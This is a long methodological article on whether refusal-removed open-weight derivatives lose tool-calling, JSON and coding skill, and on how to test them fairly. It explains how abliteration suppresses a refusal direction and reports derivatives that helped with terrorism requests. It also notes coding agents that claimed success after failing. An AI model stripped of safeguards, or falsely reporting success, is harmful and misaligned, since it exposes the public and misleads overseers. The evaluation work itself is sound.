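# Does removing refusals from an open-weight model harm its tool calls, code and structured output?

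## What refusal removal changes, and what technical usefulness means

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what text the model produces. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model, run it privately and change it. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on their developers' servers. The open-weight families that people alter most often are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma.

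Developers train most open-weight models to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. The training is imperfect, so the models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some innocent ones. Other people then publish altered copies that refuse far less. Below, *original* means the model as its developer published it, and *derivative* means a copy altered to refuse less.

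Many derivatives come with the promise that only the refusals have been removed. Published sources disagree about this. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) says that in earlier experiments, removing refusals did not substantially lower performance on general tasks or benchmarks. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, warns of measurable degradation and of behaviour that can differ significantly from the original model's. Both statements are about general performance, and neither shows whether a derivative still fills in a function's arguments correctly, writes working code or completes a twenty-step job.

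### Two kinds of derivative

Abliteration edits a model's weights to suppress the internal signal that leads to refusal, without ordinary retraining. An uncensored fine-tune is a model trained further on examples that answer requests it would previously have refused. Some publishers combine the two methods. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by an AI security company, describes a modified model, commissioned by the commercial service Venice.ai, that was made using both fine-tuning and a direct edit.

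Abliteration teaches the model nothing new, so any damage to its tool calls must be a side effect of the edit. Fine-tuning trains the model on new examples, which may contain no tool calls, tool calls in another format, or better code than the original training data. It can therefore make the model worse or better at tasks unrelated to refusing. 10a Labs also counts merges, which blend a derivative with other models to add abilities such as reasoning. A merge changes so much at once that comparing it with the original gives poor evidence about the effects of removing refusals.

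### How common they are

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in the spring of 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. The report also cites research from NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models on the site now outnumber those that lost their guardrails by other methods.

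Other surveys give different totals because they count different things. 10a Labs found 3,471 newly made derivatives from January 2024 to early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed repackagings. Sokhansanj had found 8,608 repositories by September 2025, using search terms that included "roleplay" as well as "uncensored". Both surveys count repositories, and several repositories can hold the same model. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the repositories, and nobody measured its error rate. The totals are therefore rough, but the growth is hard to doubt. 10a Labs counted about 89 new derivatives a month before an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

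Derivatives are still a small share of the models on a site that held over two million in September 2025. Their recorded downloads total 43.1 million in Sokhansanj's data, roughly as many as the 38.4 million for one popular original, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The repackagings matter to a tester because the file a user runs has often been compressed as well as had its refusals removed, and compression alone can reduce accuracy.

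People disagree about these models because a security researcher and a would-be attacker can use the same copy. In the pilot behind *Guardrails Under Test*, two models with refusals removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests for help with terrorism. Defenders of such models object to a handful of companies deciding what anyone may ask.

### Why the edit can reach beyond refusals

A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space of thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to features of the text, such as its language or tone. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi et al. (2024) found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one such direction. They also found that suppressing this direction, which abliteration does permanently, makes the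 models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

Useful features live in the same space, and some of them may point partly the same way. The arithmetic is short. Let **r** be the refusal direction, as an arrow of length 1, and **x** any activation. Suppression subtracts the part of **x** that lies along **r**:

**x′** = **x** − (**x** · **r**) **r**

Take a useful feature **f**, also of length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between **f** and **r**. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Since **f** · **r** = c, the edit turns **f** into **f** − c**r**, whose squared length is 1 − 2c² + c², or 1 − c². The feature therefore loses a fraction c² of its squared length. At c = 0.2 the loss is 4%, which reduces the length by about 2%. At c = 0.5 the loss is 25%.

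Two random directions in a space of d dimensions overlap very little. Their c² averages 1/d, which is about 0.02% for 4,096 dimensions. A larger overlap requires some real relationship between the feature and refusal.

The effect of a 4% loss on tool calls depends on how later parts of the model use **f**, so the figure does not predict 4% more failures. If a later part responds to **f** along a direction **w**, the strength of that response after the edit is **w** · **f** − c(**w** · **r**). The response is unchanged when **w** is at right angles to **r**, even if c is large, and drops to zero when **w** points along **r**, even if c is small. Predicting the change therefore requires **w** · **r** as well as c. Later layers can also partly compensate for an edit, as Young (2026) notes from earlier studies in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*. Even zero overlap does not guarantee that an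 edit has no effect, since Young cites work in which directions at right angles to each other still failed to behave independently when researchers intervened on them.

In the last step, the model chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word) based on its scores for the possible tokens. A small shift in those scores can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied, but not when one leads by a wide margin. The overlap argument shows that side effects are possible, but their size has to be measured.

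The most suspect side effect is that a model may also stop holding back when a request is incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined these refusals alongside safety refusals. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the different kinds of refusal had distinct directions, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them and some pairs close to a right angle. Suppressing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the other kinds of requests. A broader edit suppressed refusals of every kind.

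Joad and colleagues did not test tool calls, but using tools well sometimes means waiting to make a call. If a user asks for a booking without giving a date, the model should ask for one. A modified model that has lost the habit of holding back may instead invent a date and make a well-formed call with it.

### How a tool call works

A language model produces only text. A tool call is text in an agreed format that specifies a function for software to run and the arguments to pass to it. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide for developers, explains the process with a weather example.

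The developer first describes the tool by giving its name, its arguments, their types, and a plain sentence on the purpose of each. The example's function, `get_current_temperature`, takes a location and a unit, which must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit". Software turns the description into a schema, a machine-readable statement of which fields, types and values an output may have.

Next, a file called the chat template turns messages and tool descriptions into the exact text the model reads. Hugging Face's *Tool Use, Unified* notes that some models expect tool descriptions as schemas in JSON, a common text format for structured data, while others expect Python function headers. It adds that there are small incompatibilities even among the models that use JSON. A faulty template can ruin tool calls without any change to the weights.

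A user then asks for the temperature in Paris, and the model generates this, between a marker that opens a tool call and one that closes it:

```json
{"name": "get_current_temperature",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

The user mentioned neither France nor Celsius. The model added France, and it added Celsius because the developer's instructions asked for the local unit.

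A small program called a parser scans the output for the markers, extracts the text between them and converts it into data. The software around the model, called a harness, checks the arguments against the schema and runs the function. Hugging Face notes that "a model cannot actually call the tool itself." The function returns 22, the harness adds that number to the conversation as text, and the model writes to the user that it is 22°C in Paris. An agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools repeatedly, may go through this loop dozens of times.

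A tool call doesn't have to be in JSON. According to Google's function-calling guide, Gemma 4 writes the function's name followed by arguments in its own notation. A parser for another model family would not detect the call.

### Why one character matters

People correct small errors as they read, so the typo in "The temprature in Paris is 22°C" does the user no harm. But if the call above were missing its last brace, the parser would have no valid JSON to convert, so no function would run. If "Celsius" were written with a capital C, the text would still parse, but the schema wouldn't permit the value, and a strict harness would reject it.

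Armin Ronacher, a software developer, traced a case of this kind in *Better Models* (2026). Pi, a coding agent, has an edit tool that takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic, kept adding fields that the schema does not contain, such as `requireUnique`. In the failed calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new texts were correct to the byte, but Pi rejected the calls because of the extra fields. The errors began at the end of a long string, where the model should have written a closing brace but sometimes wrote a comma, which must be followed by another field.

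In one user's session the failure rate was around 20%, but a single fresh request did not reproduce the failures, so a test made only of short, isolated prompts would have missed them. The failures also occurred in Claude Opus 4.8, which still has its refusals. A tester who saw such failures in a derivative without running the original model could easily blame refusal removal for a fault the original already had.

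Constrained decoding can prevent many errors of form by stopping the sampler (the component that picks each next token) from choosing a token that would break the schema. A strict mode of this sort eliminated the invented fields in Ronacher's runs. vLLM, a popular program for running open models, enforces the schema if the developer names a function or requires a call, according to its documentation, *Tool Calling*. In the "auto" setting, the model generates freely, so its arguments may be malformed.

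Enforcement ensures a call that parses, "not a high-quality one", in vLLM's words. A derivative could therefore score perfectly on form under enforcement even if its output without enforcement had become worse. It is hard to interpret a result without knowing whether enforcement was on.

### Form, content and the finished task

Technical usefulness, then, is at least three questions. Is the form intact? Is the content right? Does the whole task get done?

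The answers can differ. A call for the temperature in Paris, Texas, passes every format check but gives a traveller in France the wrong temperature. Ronacher's edits had the right content, but in a form that Pi would not accept. In either case, the task may still succeed or fail. Pi returns an error message after a rejected call and the model usually tries again, so a broken call may delay the task by only a few seconds. An agent whose every call is valid and sensible can still stop halfway and report that it has finished. Similarly, code can compile but fail its tests, or pass its tests without solving the user's problem.

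A refusal fits none of these categories. Suppose the original model declines a harmless request to write a port scanner for the user's own network. Its reply contains no JSON, so a careless scorer will count it as a formatting error. The derivative answers in valid JSON and appears to have become better at JSON, when only its willingness to answer has changed. The original's refusal still fails the user, so it should be reported in a separate column.

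## Making the original and the derivative comparable

Testing only the derivative and taking the original's score from its developer's announcement can make a difference in test method look like damage from removing refusals. In Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, an August 2026 comparison of Google's Gemma 4 12B with twelve derivatives, the original scored roughly 25 points below Google's published figures on multiple-choice tests, because Google let the model reason before answering and the local method did not.

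Both models therefore have to run locally, under the same settings. Abliterlitics is an open-source toolkit for examining derivatives. Its results cited below are from unreviewed practitioner tests, so they are better evidence of how comparisons go wrong than of how good any one derivative is.

### The weights

The first control is the exact parent checkpoint, the saved version of the weights from which the derivative was made. Developers often publish several versions under similar names, and testing against the wrong one introduces differences in knowledge and style as well as tool calls, some of which may favour the derivative. Comparing the weight files block by block usually exposes the mistake, since a direct edit tends to leave many blocks unchanged. In nine of the ten abliterated Gemma copies, at least half of the 666 blocks were identical to the original's. The tenth had changes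 in 620, so a broad difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove the parent is wrong.

Testers may also want to confirm that the server has loaded the intended model. Abliterlitics found that vLLM kept only the last of several add-on weight files, without warning, when the tester repeated a launch option. A fault like that can produce near-identical results for the original and the derivative, which could be mistaken for proof that removing refusals did no harm.

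The original and the derivative should also have the same numerical precision. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, and a mismatch typically shows as a small loss across many tasks. *IntentKV* (2026), a paper on running agents efficiently, sets aside its poor results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b because the available hardware forced a quantization mismatch and the model's native 4-bit release remained untested. Matching the number of bits isn't enough, because two quantizers can round the same weights differently. The Warsaw Stock Exchange study, discussed under the measured results on tool calls, had mismatched quantizers as well as a stale chat template.

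Rounding can also hide an effect. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has no value between 1 and about 1.0078, so an edit that moves a weight from 1 to 1.0005 disappears when the file is saved in BF16. This happened to most of the edited weights in two of the Gemma derivatives, so Abliterlitics had to apply those derivatives' edits at higher precision while the model ran. A test of the saved files would have found little harm because those files contained little of the edit.

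### The text going in

The tokenizer splits text into tokens and assigns each a number. With the wrong tokenizer, the model receives numbers that stood for other text during training. A large mismatch produces gibberish on every prompt, but a subtle one is harder to spot. For example, if the tokenizer splits a tool-call marker into ordinary tokens instead of giving it its reserved number, conversation stays normal and only tool calls get worse.

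Chat-template faults can also harm tool calls while leaving replies to ordinary questions good. If a template omits the tool descriptions, the model answers in prose or guesses at function names. Two testers can get quite different behaviour from identical weights if their template settings differ. Gemma 4 12B's template, for example, has a switch for reasoning before the answer, which is off by default.

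To check the prompt token by token:

1. Write a few fixed conversations. Include a plain question, a request with two tools attached, and an exchange that already contains a tool call and its result.
2. Pass each conversation through each model's own template and tokenizer, and save the resulting lists of token numbers.
3. Compare the lists position by position. At the first difference, convert the neighbouring tokens back into text and read them.
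4. Do the same with the prompt the server logs for a live request, since the server may apply a template of its own.

Suppose the original's token list for the two-tool request has 412 tokens and the derivative's has 371, and the missing 41 are the description of the second tool. The derivative's failure to call that tool is then not evidence about its weights. Smaller differences arise because some templates insert today's date and some set-ups add the start-of-text token twice.

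Some derivatives ship with faulty files. Six of the twelve Gemma copies had broken configuration files, and one used outdated labels for its weights. Abliterlitics fixed the copies by using files from the original and renaming the labels, without changing any weights. Those faults were obvious because they stopped the models from loading, but a stale template is easier to miss because it loads without an error message.

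Using the original's tokenizer and template for both models isolates the effect of the changed weights, but a user who downloads the derivative gets the files that come with it. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, make a similar distinction between comparing models through a fixed interface and measuring a complete system. If the files differ, the derivative needs two runs, one with the original's files and one as published. An uncensored fine-tune trained on a different template may do badly in the first run only because the format is unfamiliar.

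### The text coming out

The tool-call parser has to match the format the model writes. Otherwise the tool-call score drops towards zero, even though the raw text may contain good calls. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes matching the two before testing. *IntentKV* reports a mismatch with GLM-4-9B-Chat, where the serving program's parser returned garbage because it was written for later GLM models with a different tokenizer and template family. Adapting the parser would have taken an estimated 100 to 150 lines of code.

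A broken parser can even raise part of a score. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls. One part of it rewards a model for making no call when no tool fits. Minerva-7B scored 99.9% on that part and 0.0% on all the parts that require calls. If the parser misses every call a derivative makes, the derivative will appear to have become better at avoiding unneeded calls.

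The way a model receives tool descriptions also affects its score. A tester can send them in a dedicated field of the request or write them into the prompt as text. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano scored 37.0% on multi-turn tasks with the dedicated field and 0.8% with text descriptions. On one group of single-turn tasks, it did better with text descriptions, scoring 76.7% compared with 65.4% with the dedicated field. Where a model supported both modes, Sassella and colleagues reported the better result. That is reasonable for a ranking, but doing the same here could mean comparing the original in one mode with the derivative in the other.

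Serving software can determine a test's result before the model runs. Tang and Zheng sent equivalent tool requests to four popular serving programs. Ollama rejected them for Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma-3, while llama.cpp ran the same weight files. vLLM rejected tool requests under its default settings, and SGLang accepted them but returned the call as ordinary text. The test harness recorded Ollama's rejections as replies without a tool call, so a careless analysis would have scored both models at 0%.

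Ollama bases that decision on a flag in each model's template. A derivative repackaged with an incomplete template could therefore score zero on the same software where its original does well. An exact zero, or the same error message on every item, is a good reason to suspect the server.

NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) is a useful attempt to sort such failures by origin. It covers tool requests sent to several models through Dynamo, NVIDIA's serving software. It separates failures that probably come from the parser or the interface, such as a call left as raw text, from replies in which the model probably failed to do the task. It counts timeouts as Dynamo failures and sets unclear cases aside for inspection.

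Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 failed 22 of 36 requests on the June release, and NVIDIA attributed 21 of those failures to Dynamo. On a newer build, the same model failed 2 of 36. NVIDIA attributed neither failure to Dynamo, and both came from one scenario that it ran in two request modes. A tester who ran the original on the newer build and the derivative on the June release could have found a gap of 20 failures even if their weights were identical.

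OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, by contrast, failed 14 of 48 requests on both builds, and NVIDIA attributed only 2 of those failures to Dynamo. The remaining 12 fall under "other", which combines model behaviour with unclear cases, so they can't all be counted as model failures. NVIDIA was also classifying faults in its own product. Even so, the Kimi result is hard to explain by anything except the software.

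A tester can make the same separation by saving the raw output, which is the text as the model generated it, before the parser processes it. Servers often strip special markers by default, and the tester has to turn that option off. Each failed call then goes through these questions in order:

1. Did the request reach the model? A rejection, or a timeout before any output, is a serving failure.
2. Is the output empty or cut off? If so, check the token limit and the stop settings. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, lists a token cap as a typical cause of empty output.
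3. Does the raw text contain a complete call in the model's own format? If it does and the parser returned nothing, the parser failed. Running the saved text through a corrected parser will confirm this without running the model again.
4. Did the model write prose, a malformed call or the wrong call? If the rendered prompt was correct, the failure belongs to the model.

*AgentRobustBench* also classifies errors from the raw text. However, its category for replies without a usable call includes both refusals ("I cannot help with this request") and claims that a tool timed out, so a tester would have to separate the two.

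### Sampling and the token limit

Temperature, the main sampling setting, determines how often the software picks a less likely token. If the derivative runs at a higher temperature than the original, its output will vary more between runs and may contain more malformed calls. Defaults can differ between model packages, so the tester should specify every sampling setting. Constrained decoding has to be on for both models or off for both.

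Temperature 0, which always takes the top-scoring token, doesn't guarantee repeatable results. Abliterlitics ran one derivative twice at that setting on 400 prompts, and the verdicts agreed on 96.5% of them and changed on about 14. Small samples are even riskier. Tang and Zheng saw a clear trend in a pilot with three runs per model, but it disappeared with eight.

The output-token limit caused the most instructive fault in these tests. Abliterlitics compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with three derivatives on GSM8K, which consists of school-level maths word problems. According to a copy of the results hosted by FriendliAI, the testing program allowed 256 tokens per answer by default. The original wrote a long preamble before solving each problem, so the limit cut off 53% of its answers before they reached the result. The derivatives were more concise, so the limit cut off fewer of their answers.

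With output limited to 256 tokens, the original scored 34.5% on mathematics and one derivative scored 60.3%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, they scored 83.9% and 91.5%. The gap shrank from 26 points to 8, so most of the derivative's apparent gain came from a difference in answer length.

The remaining lead of nearly 8 points may be real for that particular copy, but all the models ran in 4-bit form. Abliterlitics assumes this compression preserves the differences between them, though it could have hurt the original more. In a companion test of a smaller model, also copied by FriendliAI, the 2,048-token limit still cut off about 3 to 4% of answers.

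In a tool-call test, a low token limit could also cut off a long argument before its closing brace, which would look like a syntax error. Most servers record why generation stopped, so a tester can check whether the limit was responsible.

Stop sequences, strings that end generation when they appear, can cause similar damage. An early Gemma run returned no answer for 92% of GSM8K problems. Abliterlitics traced this partly to worked examples that sent the model into loops and partly to the stop sequence "Question:", which cut its reasoning short. The original and the derivative must also be scored with the same rule for extracting answers. In *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a test of a smaller Gemma, one derivative scored 60.4% under a strict rule and 81.0% under a flexible one.

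### Answers that never arrive

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. In a thinking loop, the reasoning goes on until the token limit ends it, and the user gets no answer. One Gemma 4 12B derivative did this on 19.6% of the GSM8K problems. Abliterlitics gives these figures:

| | Original | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Problems answered, of 1,319 | 1,219 | 1,060 |
| Unfinished | 7.6% | 19.6% |
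| Correct, all problems | 82.0% | 71.4% |
| Correct, answered problems only | 88.7% | 88.9% |

The derivative left 159 more problems unfinished than the original and solved about 139 fewer. If it had answered those 159 with its usual 88.9% accuracy, it would have solved about 141 more, which accounts for the whole gap.

Abliterlitics goes too far in calling the answered-only score the true measure of capability, because the two models answered different sets of problems, and the ones the derivative left unfinished may have been harder. If the derivative finished only problems that the original also finished, and the original got 80 of the extra 159 wrong, then the original would have scored about 94.5% on the 1,060 problems both answered, against the derivative's 88.9%, but the table would be the same. A fairer comparison uses only the problems both models answered, of which there were at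 least 960.

Other results from the same derivative suggest some damage beyond looping. It lost 4.9 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Abliterlitics scored the exam without letting the models write any reasoning, so looping could not have caused the loss.

Both scores belong in the results. The overall score estimates how often a user gets a correct answer. A loop is a failure for that user, and in an agent it can stall a whole job. The answered-only score helps a tester find the cause of failures, since a model that reasons well but sometimes fails to stop needs a different fix from one that reasons badly. Rerunning the unfinished items with a higher limit will show which ones were just slow.

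Looping affected only some of the derivatives. Four of the twelve left between 19.6% and 38.2% of problems unfinished, while the other eight left between 6.9% and 8.6%, close to the original's 7.6%.

Loops can also inflate a score in agent tests. Tang and Zheng ran a small Qwen model eight times on one kind of task. Seven runs failed within two turns, but the other repeated valid calls for 41 turns. The share of valid calls was 85% when every turn counted equally, but 34% when every run did.

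### Checklist

- Run both models locally, and confirm the parent by comparing weight files.
- Use the same precision and the same quantizer.
- Compare the rendered prompts token by token, including prompts with tools. If the derivative's own files differ, run it again as published.
- Fix the parser, the way tools are described, the server version and its launch options.
- Set the sampling values, stop sequences, extraction rule and token limit explicitly.
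- Save the raw output and the reason each generation stopped.
- Count rejected requests, timeouts, cut-off answers and refusals separately.
- Report the score on all items, the share unfinished and the score on answered items.
- Run the original a second time with nothing changed. The section on flip rates explains how to use the difference between the two runs.

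## Scoring whether a tool call, a JSON object or a program is valid

After running both models under the same settings, the tester has to decide what counts as a valid output. A single pass/fail score is too coarse, because a missing brace and a wrong argument have different causes. A user may also never notice the missing brace if the software repairs it.

### Seven levels of a tool call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the standard test of tool calls, includes items simple enough to check by hand. One appears in *BFCL*, the documentation for a UK government version of the test. The tool calculates a binomial probability from a number of trials `n`, a number of successes `k` and a chance of success `p`. A request that fits it would be: "My coin lands heads 60% of the time. What is the chance of exactly 5 heads in 20 tosses?" The answer is about 0.13%, and the correct call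 in JSON is:

```json
{"name": "calc_binomial_probability",
 "arguments": {"n": 20, "k": 5, "p": 0.6}}
```

Suppose the model also has a tool named `calc_cumulative_probability`, which takes the same arguments and returns the chance of `k` or fewer successes. An output can then fail at any of seven levels:

| Level | An output that fails there |
|---|---|
| The model answers | "I can't help with gambling." |
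| The output parses | The call above without its last brace |
| It satisfies the schema | `{"n": 20, "k": 5}` as the arguments, with no `p` |
| It names the right tool | `calc_cumulative_probability` with the same arguments |
| Its arguments are right | `{"n": 20, "k": 5, "p": 0.4}`, which uses the chance of tails |
| It executes | The correct call, but the function's server times out |
| The task succeeds | The function returns 0.0013 and the model tells the user "about 13%" |

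Recording the level at which each output fails shows where a derivative performs worse than the original model. For instance, more parsing failures would suggest a problem with format, and more wrong arguments a problem with interpreting the request. Timeouts usually aren't caused by the model, so they belong with the serving failures.

A model can fail an earlier level and still give the user the right answer, for example by ignoring the tool and working out 0.13% in prose. The tester should decide before the test whether that counts as task success.

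Requests that need several calls can also be scored with or without partial credit. *UniToolCall* (2026), a framework for training and testing tool use, reports both a strict score, which is zero if any call is wrong, and a flexible one, which gives credit for the share of calls that are right. If the user asks about two coins and the model gets one of the two calls right, it scores 0 on the strict measure and 0.5 on the flexible one. A derivative that tends to get the last of several calls wrong would score much lower on the strict measure.

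### JSON objects and code

The levels for a JSON object are similar, except that no tool is involved. Suppose the request is to turn "two chairs at €120 each" into an item, a quantity and a total. A trailing comma stops the output from parsing under strict rules. `"quantity": "two"` parses but breaks a schema that requires a number. `"total": 120` satisfies the schema but is wrong, because the total should be 240.

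Many models wrap their JSON in a Markdown code fence, which a strict parser rejects and a lenient one strips. If a derivative differs from the original model only in adding the fence, its score could fall from 100% valid to 0% under the strict parser, so the tester has to state which parser applies.

For code, the scorer must first extract the program from the reply, then check that it parses, compiles and passes its tests. A refusal contains no program, so it needs its own column here too.

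A model asked for a Python function that solves the coin problem might put the function in one code block and an example of its use in the next. A scorer that keeps only the last block would then lose the function. A missing colon stops the program from parsing. Python users don't normally compile their programs, so the nearest equivalent to compiling is loading the file. The line `from math import combination` parses, but loading fails because the function is called `comb`. A program that leaves out the probability of the 15 tails loads and runs but returns a "probability" of about 1,206, which any sensible test would catch.

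Running without errors is weak evidence that code does its job. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave coding agents tasks in business management software. One rule was to order only from American vendors. The agent wrote valid code that did not implement this rule. It accepted vendors with "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" in their names, although the database had a field for each vendor's country.

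The agents ran on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and almost always reported success, even when they had failed. Ivanov and colleagues therefore scored each job by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. Testers comparing an original model with its derivative should do the same where possible, because the derivative could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

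### How BFCL compares calls

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, give the difficulty of judging whether a call is valid as one reason why no standard test existed before theirs. The crudest method compares the model's call with the expected one as text. It would reject this version of the coin call:

`calc_binomial_probability(p=0.60, k=5, n=20)`

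A model's call might differ from the expected `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)` only in the order of its arguments and a trailing zero. BFCL converts each call into a syntax tree rather than comparing the text. A syntax tree is a data structure with the function's name at the top and a branch for each argument. The two trees contain the same names and values, so the calls match.

*UniACE* (2026), a testing framework that restates BFCL's rules for a language model to apply as judge, checks the function's name first and then the arguments. The name must match exactly, so `Get_Weather` fails if the answer key has `get_weather`. Tree matching can cover thousands of functions without running them. Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, a post about a joint project with Berkeley, describes it as "still the gold standard" for calls made without worked examples.

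Tree matching doesn't detect when two different calls do the same job. `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)` counts tails instead of heads and gives the same probability, but it fails if the answer key contains only the original call. BFCL also scores some items by executing the call, which *Hammer* (2024), a paper on small function-calling models, describes as a further check of accuracy. The coin item is scored this way, by comparing results, so the call that counts tails would pass unless the two results differed in the last decimal place.

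Scoring a call by executing it can also miss errors, because a wrong call can return the right result by luck. Ivanov and colleagues point out that BFCL's tests of names and arguments don't cover whether the model followed a policy.

### When the model should ask or make no call

BFCL has a category for requests that the model should answer without a tool, such as a question about what "binomial" means. It marks any output in this category correct if its decoder can't extract a call, so a malformed call also passes. This may explain Minerva-7B's near-perfect score in the category. Testers should read the raw output before concluding that a derivative correctly avoided calling a tool.

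A clarifying question is harder to score. If the user says only "My coin is biased", the model should ask how biased before calculating anything. Later versions of BFCL added multi-turn conversations, according to its package page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, and half of these have a turn on which a value or a tool is missing. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) shows that the official scorer never checks what the model does on that turn.

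BFCL's scorer compares the model's calls with a reference list for each turn. When the model should ask the user for missing information, the list is empty and the scorer skips the turn. In one item, the user wants to buy a stock but doesn't name it. A model that guesses and places an order is penalized only if the order causes a mismatch later, while a model that asks which stock to buy gets no credit. The user is a fixed script that can't answer questions, so a model that asks again on a later turn, when the reference expects a call, fails the whole item. BFCL's maintainers once checked that models made no calls on these turns, but they removed the check after eight days, in November 2024.

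Liu and Han noticed that BFCL already contains what it needs to score the decision. Each of these conversations has a twin in which nothing is missing. On 223 pairs, the complete request calls for an action that changes something, such as placing an order. The model should act on the complete version and hold back on the incomplete one. Decision accuracy is the average of the two rates:

½ × (share of complete requests on which it acts + share of incomplete requests on which it holds back)

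A model that always acts scores 50%, and so does one that never does. Three of the seven models in the comparison show how far this measure can depart from the official one:

| | Official score, incomplete items | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |

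The differences in decision accuracy are small, and gpt-5.4 ranked first of the seven in only 78% of resamples. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and Han added a line to gpt-5.4's prompt telling it to act without asking questions or refusing. Its official score rose by 13.5 and 16 points on the two kinds of incomplete conversation, and by 23.5 points on the complete twins. Its decision accuracy changed by only 1.1 points, with an interval from −2.5 to +4.8. When a value was missing, it attempted an action on 22.8% of the turns, up from 11.4%.

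Removing refusals could likewise make a model more likely to press on. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that a broad edit can weaken several kinds of holding back at once, so a derivative might gain on BFCL's multi-turn test mainly for this reason. gpt-5.4 passed a few conversations it had previously failed by overriding a safety refusal that the reference calls ignored. Liu and Han didn't test any derivatives, so the size of this effect is unknown. Their scorer runs on saved BFCL output, so applying it to both the original and the derivative takes little extra work.

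### When the scorer is wrong

Some of BFCL's answer keys are wrong too. Liu and Han confirmed by hand that 31 are wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 results from four tool-calling tests and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%), including 40 of the 200 from BFCL.

In a sample of 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, the scorer marked 25 as failed, 20 of them because the final state did not match the expected one. Some of those 20 were real omissions, but others came from punctuation, fields unrelated to the task, or the scorer stopping before the model had corrected itself.

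Scorers can also reward inaction or fail correct work. In one task from τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, a user asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool, and it passed because the task expected no change to the database. In another task, the agent completed every expected action and gave the correct cost of the user's remaining flights, $708. It failed because the answer key required the text "1628", a total that included flights the user was cancelling.

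Vaghasiya and colleagues have an interest in finding fault with other benchmarks because they propose their own, and the BFCL figure comes from one model, MiniMax M2.7. Even so, the examples are specific enough to take seriously.

Scoring errors can shrink a real difference between an original and its derivative. Let s be a model's true success rate, a the share of its successes that the scorer fails, and b the share of its failures that the scorer passes. The observed score is then:

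s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b = b + s(1 − a − b)

If the scorer's error rates a and b are the same for both models, the observed gap between the models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. If both rates were 20%, which would produce the 20% disagreement seen on BFCL, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6. The split between false passes and false failures on BFCL is unknown.

A scorer's error rate may also differ between the models. If the derivative punctuates file contents differently, a scorer that compares states too strictly could report damage that no user would notice. Reading a sample of failures from both models is the best protection against this.

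### Refusals and the denominator

Suppose a tester sends the original model 100 harmless requests that each need a tool. The model refuses 8, produces schema-valid calls for 87 and produces invalid calls for the other 5. Its validity rate is 87% of all requests (87/100) or 94.6% of the requests it answered (87/92).

The 87% measures how often a request produces a call that software can use, while the 94.6% measures how often the model gets the form right when it tries. The 94.6% is the better starting point for judging whether removing refusals damaged the model's formatting, because it leaves out requests the original model declined to answer.

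Now suppose the derivative refuses nothing and produces 92 valid calls:

| | Original | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 8 | 0 |
| Answered with an invalid call | 5 | 8 |
| Valid calls | 87 | 92 |
| Valid, share of requests | 87% | 92% |
| Valid, share of answers | 94.6% | 92% |

The derivative has gained 5 points on one measure and lost 2.6 on the other, so a publisher or a critic could accurately quote whichever result suited them.

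The loss may still come entirely from requests that the original refused, not from damage. If 5 of the derivative's 92 valid calls answer those requests, the other 87 fall among the 92 requests that both models answered, where the original also had 87 valid calls. The two models then have the same validity rate on the shared requests, and the derivative's overall rate is lower only because it got 3 of the 8 additional requests wrong. Pairing the results item by item shows this, as the section on flip rates explains.

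Raw counts let readers calculate whichever percentage they need. This table should exclude requests where the right response is a question or no call, since even a schema-valid call would be a mistake.

### How repairs and retries hide errors

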